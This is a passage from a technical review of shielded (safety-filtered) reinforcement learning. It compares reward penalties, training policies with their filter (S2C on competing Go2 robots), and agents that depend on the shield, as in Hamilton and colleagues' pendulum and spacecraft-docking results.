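| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
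| Navigation among obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |

Putting the shield in the policy without a remedy did much worse on the two harder tasks, partly because some runs never converged. Adding a remedy generally made it match or beat the other approach, but it took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The direct penalty worked best for navigation, where the best safe action often lies at the edge of the safe set.

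Penalties sometimes reduced returns or led to more corrections. On the pendulum, a reward penalty with a weight of 2 lowered TD3's return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task, every remedy lowered A2C's return, and a reward penalty with a weight of 1 raised corrections from 57 to 100 per episode. The mobile robot trained by Thumm, Pelat and Althoff was also sensitive to the size of the penalty. According to Markgraf and colleagues, penalties proportional to the size of the correction often work better than constant ones, and Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on a real quadrotor.

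### Policies that train with their filter

A shield that blocks only unsafe actions leaves every safe policy available, including the best one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a shield need not reduce the performance a learner can eventually reach. Real shields usually block some safe actions too, and the proof covers only a single learner.

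*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to competing robots. In the main test, two simulated Unitree Go2 robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres each tried to reach the opponent's line first. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The method, S2C, first trains a safety filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with the filter on and keeps the same filter afterwards. The policy is not penalised when the filter intervenes.

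The comparison included policies that received the filter only after training. The table shows results for two of the four training methods compared with S2C, in the main game and in another where one robot attacks a line that the other defends.

| Training method | Main game: wins | Main game: games without a violation | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
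| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| The same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

In the main game, adding the filter after training made all four kinds of policy safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In attack and defence, it lowered the win rates of three of the four by 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies repeatedly proposed unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them. S2C, which trained with the same filter, won far more often. This is good evidence that a policy should train with the filter it will use.

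The team also tested a real robot as both attacker and defender against a person. S2C achieved its goal in 70% of ten trials in each role, compared with 50% as attacker and 60% as defender for the next best method. The other methods didn't use a filter in these trials, so the results don't separate the benefit of training with the filter from the benefit of using one.

The theory assumes a perfect filter, but this one was built from neural networks, and about one in ten simulated games still ended with the S2C robot committing a violation. The results are therefore evidence about performance but don't guarantee safety.

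### Removing the shield after training

Action aliasing also explains why removing a shield can be dangerous. If the braking car's learner proposes coasting and the shield always corrects it, the learner may never learn to propose braking. The car then stops safely throughout training but crashes once someone switches the shield off. The lane-changing learners of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff collided in about a quarter of scenarios when tested without their shield.

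In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined this dependence by training 880 agents on a pendulum task and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. They varied the algorithm, the type of shield and the method of recording, then tested the agents with and without the shield.

In the docking tasks, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. The table shows success rates for PPO with a shield that, much like Bastani's, simulates a backup controller.

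| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents often became dependent on the corrections in two-dimensional docking, but never on the pendulum. Even with identical settings, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random numbers used in training. Agents trained with on-policy PPO became dependent more often than those trained with off-policy SAC. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it. In the docking tasks, the penalty was only 0.001 points per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 point for docking, and the researchers left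 the effect of larger penalties to future work.

The type of shield mattered too. Hamilton and colleagues had the best results with shields that let the learner act freely up to the edge of a precomputed safe region, then handed control to a backup controller. Shields that made the smallest possible correction led to success earlier in training, but the agents needed more data to reach a high reward. They suggest that late intervention gives the learner more varied experience. Their results agree with the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, in which replacement did better than projection.

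Training with a shield may not be the best preparation for a policy that has to work without one. Agents trained without a shield and penalized for violations were consistently among the best in unshielded tests. PPO agents trained with a shield and penalized for its interventions often did even better, but SAC agents didn't show this advantage consistently. Training without a shield is only an option where violations do no harm, such as in simulation.

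Hamilton and colleagues also question many reports that safe methods learn better. When they tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that some had given the safe learner easier starting positions or more careful tuning, or had made only the unprotected learner practise recovering from crashes. Once they corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared. Their criticism doesn't affect proofs that a shield prevents violations.

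The simplest way to handle a policy's dependence on the shield is to keep the shield, as Bejarano and colleagues assume. Engineers who want to remove it, for example because the robot's computer is too slow to run it, need to test the policy without it first. Success with the shield is a poor predictor of success without it, since the two-dimensional docking agents succeeded in 92% of tests with the shield and only 34% without it.
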